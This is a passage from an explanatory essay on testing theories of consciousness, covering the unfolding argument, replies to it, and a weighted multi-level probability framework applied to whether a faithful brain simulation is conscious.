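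Matching networks can be proved to exist, at least if a very close approximation is good enough. "Unfolding" a network means replacing its loops with a longer chain of parts. In practice, one group of researchers built a network without feedback that played Atari video games better than people do, and another group achieved the same performance with a network that had feedback. According to Doerig and colleagues, stimulating a brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses does not avoid the problem, because the stimulation is another input that an unfolded network could also process.

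So for any experiment in which feedback accompanies reports of seeing, there could be a system that gives the same reports without feedback. If that system is conscious, the theories are false. If their supporters insist that it isn't, Doerig and colleagues say, their only evidence is the theory itself, and their position is no longer scientific. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes the problem to the lack of any fixed connection between the physical process that supposedly generates consciousness and a system's inputs and outputs.

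Tononi and Koch accept part of this. In *Consciousness*, they conclude that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, because two systems can behave identically when only one of them is conscious. But *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* reports that critics have challenged the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. The premise about internal workings seems the most doubtful. Scientists can check in ordinary people whether feedback goes together with reports of experience, rather than assume it, and then use that connection where reports are missing or unreliable. But they have to assume that the connection still holds in systems very different from the people they studied.

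An unfolded network is not a functional duplicate of a brain, so this argument doesn't count against the parity principle. But a faithful simulation also has the same inputs and outputs as the brain it copies, so if scientists may never use internal workings as evidence of consciousness, no experiment could settle M. Nor could functionalists test the claim, which many of them accept, that a faithful simulation is conscious and a lookup table with the same outputs is not.

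Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply to critics by challenging the foundations of integrated information theory. They argue that if the theory is right, consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, so we cannot trust people's reports about it. But the theory starts from axioms about experience, and they think such reports are the only support for those axioms. Anyone who accepts the theory would therefore have to give up its axioms.

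This is very close to the argument that Simone has no good reason to trust her own judgement. Tononi can reply, as she can, by appealing to experience: the axioms rest on experience and not on what people say about it. That may justify his own confidence in them. But he cannot inspect anyone else's experience, so he needs other people's reports to show that the axioms hold for them too.

Even if experiments on people established the right theory of consciousness, M might remain unsettled. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* points out that some researchers treat recurrent processing theory as a form of computational functionalism, by taking "recurrent processing" to describe an algorithm. On this reading, the simulated Simone has the feedback she needs, but she may lack it if the theory requires physical loops. Human brains have both the algorithm and the loops, so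 the results of an experiment on people would fit both readings equally well.

### Weighing theories by level of description

Chandaria and colleagues propose a way to reason about particular systems while this kind of disagreement continues. They sort theories by the level of description at which everything relevant to consciousness can be found. There are five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the workings of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its surroundings. The probability that a system is conscious is then a weighted average:

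Pr(conscious) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

Each weight w is the probability that a given level is the one that matters. Each p is the probability that the system has what theories at that level require, given what we know about it. To estimate the values of p, Chandaria and colleagues use 37 indicators, such as having a model of oneself, regulating one's internal state and behaving consistently in different situations. An indicator counts for more if it is much more common in systems with the required organisation than in systems without it. Evidence at one level can also affect the estimates for other levels.

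They illustrate the method with made-up assessments of several systems. A healthy human scores 1.000 and a thermostat 0.000, whatever the weights. A fly scores 0.913 with the five weights equal. A large language model, assessed generously, scores 0.397 with equal weights, 0.793 with most of the weight on behaviour and computation, and 0.099 with most of it on the organism and its surroundings. Assessed sceptically, it scores 0.005 with equal weights.

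If Simone's simulation on an ordinary computer is faithful, it has the right behaviour and computation, so p₁ and p₂ are about 1. Suppose the computer lacks the brain's physical causal structure, and simulated bodies and surroundings don't count, so the other three are about 0. The formula then gives M a probability of w₁ + w₂. This is 0.4 for someone who gives all five levels equal weight, and 0.8 for someone who gives behaviour and computation 0.4 each. Even knowing everything about the machine would not change this number, because it is just the confidence the person already had in theories on which such a simulation is conscious.

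The framework therefore measures how well a system meets the demands of different theories, and it shows how much of a disagreement is about the theories themselves. It works only if there is a lawlike connection between a system's observable properties and its experience, and if people can discover that connection. This leaves out epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects, because such experiences would leave no evidence of the connection. It also leaves out the view that the connection exists but is beyond human understanding. Chandaria and colleagues claim that nobody could assess an unfamiliar system if either view were true, but they do not claim that either is false.

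They also assume that evidence about the system under assessment has no bearing on which level matters. This is reasonable when we don't know whether the system is conscious, but the weights can change when we do. People with complete locked-in syndrome are awake and conscious but cannot move even their eyes, and Chandaria and colleagues take this as evidence against theories based only on behaviour. A similar test of theories about computation would need a system that had the brain's computation without its physical structure and that everyone already agreed was conscious. A patient whose brain was mostly silicon would not meet the last condition, because people would disagree about whether to believe the patient's claim to be conscious.

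Chandaria and colleagues compare their method with a proposal by Tim Bayne and others that lets evidence bear on the theories more directly. Researchers would start with several tests that work well on healthy adults and gradually extend them to less familiar groups. At each step they would check which tests still agreed and revise both the tests and their idea of consciousness. Even a weak test could justify some change in confidence.

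This approach works only if patterns found in familiar cases continue into unfamiliar ones. A faithful simulation is organised very much like Simone but is physically very different from her, and people who disagree about M disagree about whether organisation or physical make-up matters more. Animals could still provide some evidence, because octopuses and birds have brains built quite differently from ours. If the tests gave similar results wherever the organisation was similar, however different the brains were, Simone would have a reason to raise M above 0.5. If the results instead varied with some feature of living cells that a computer lacks, she would have a reason to lower it.
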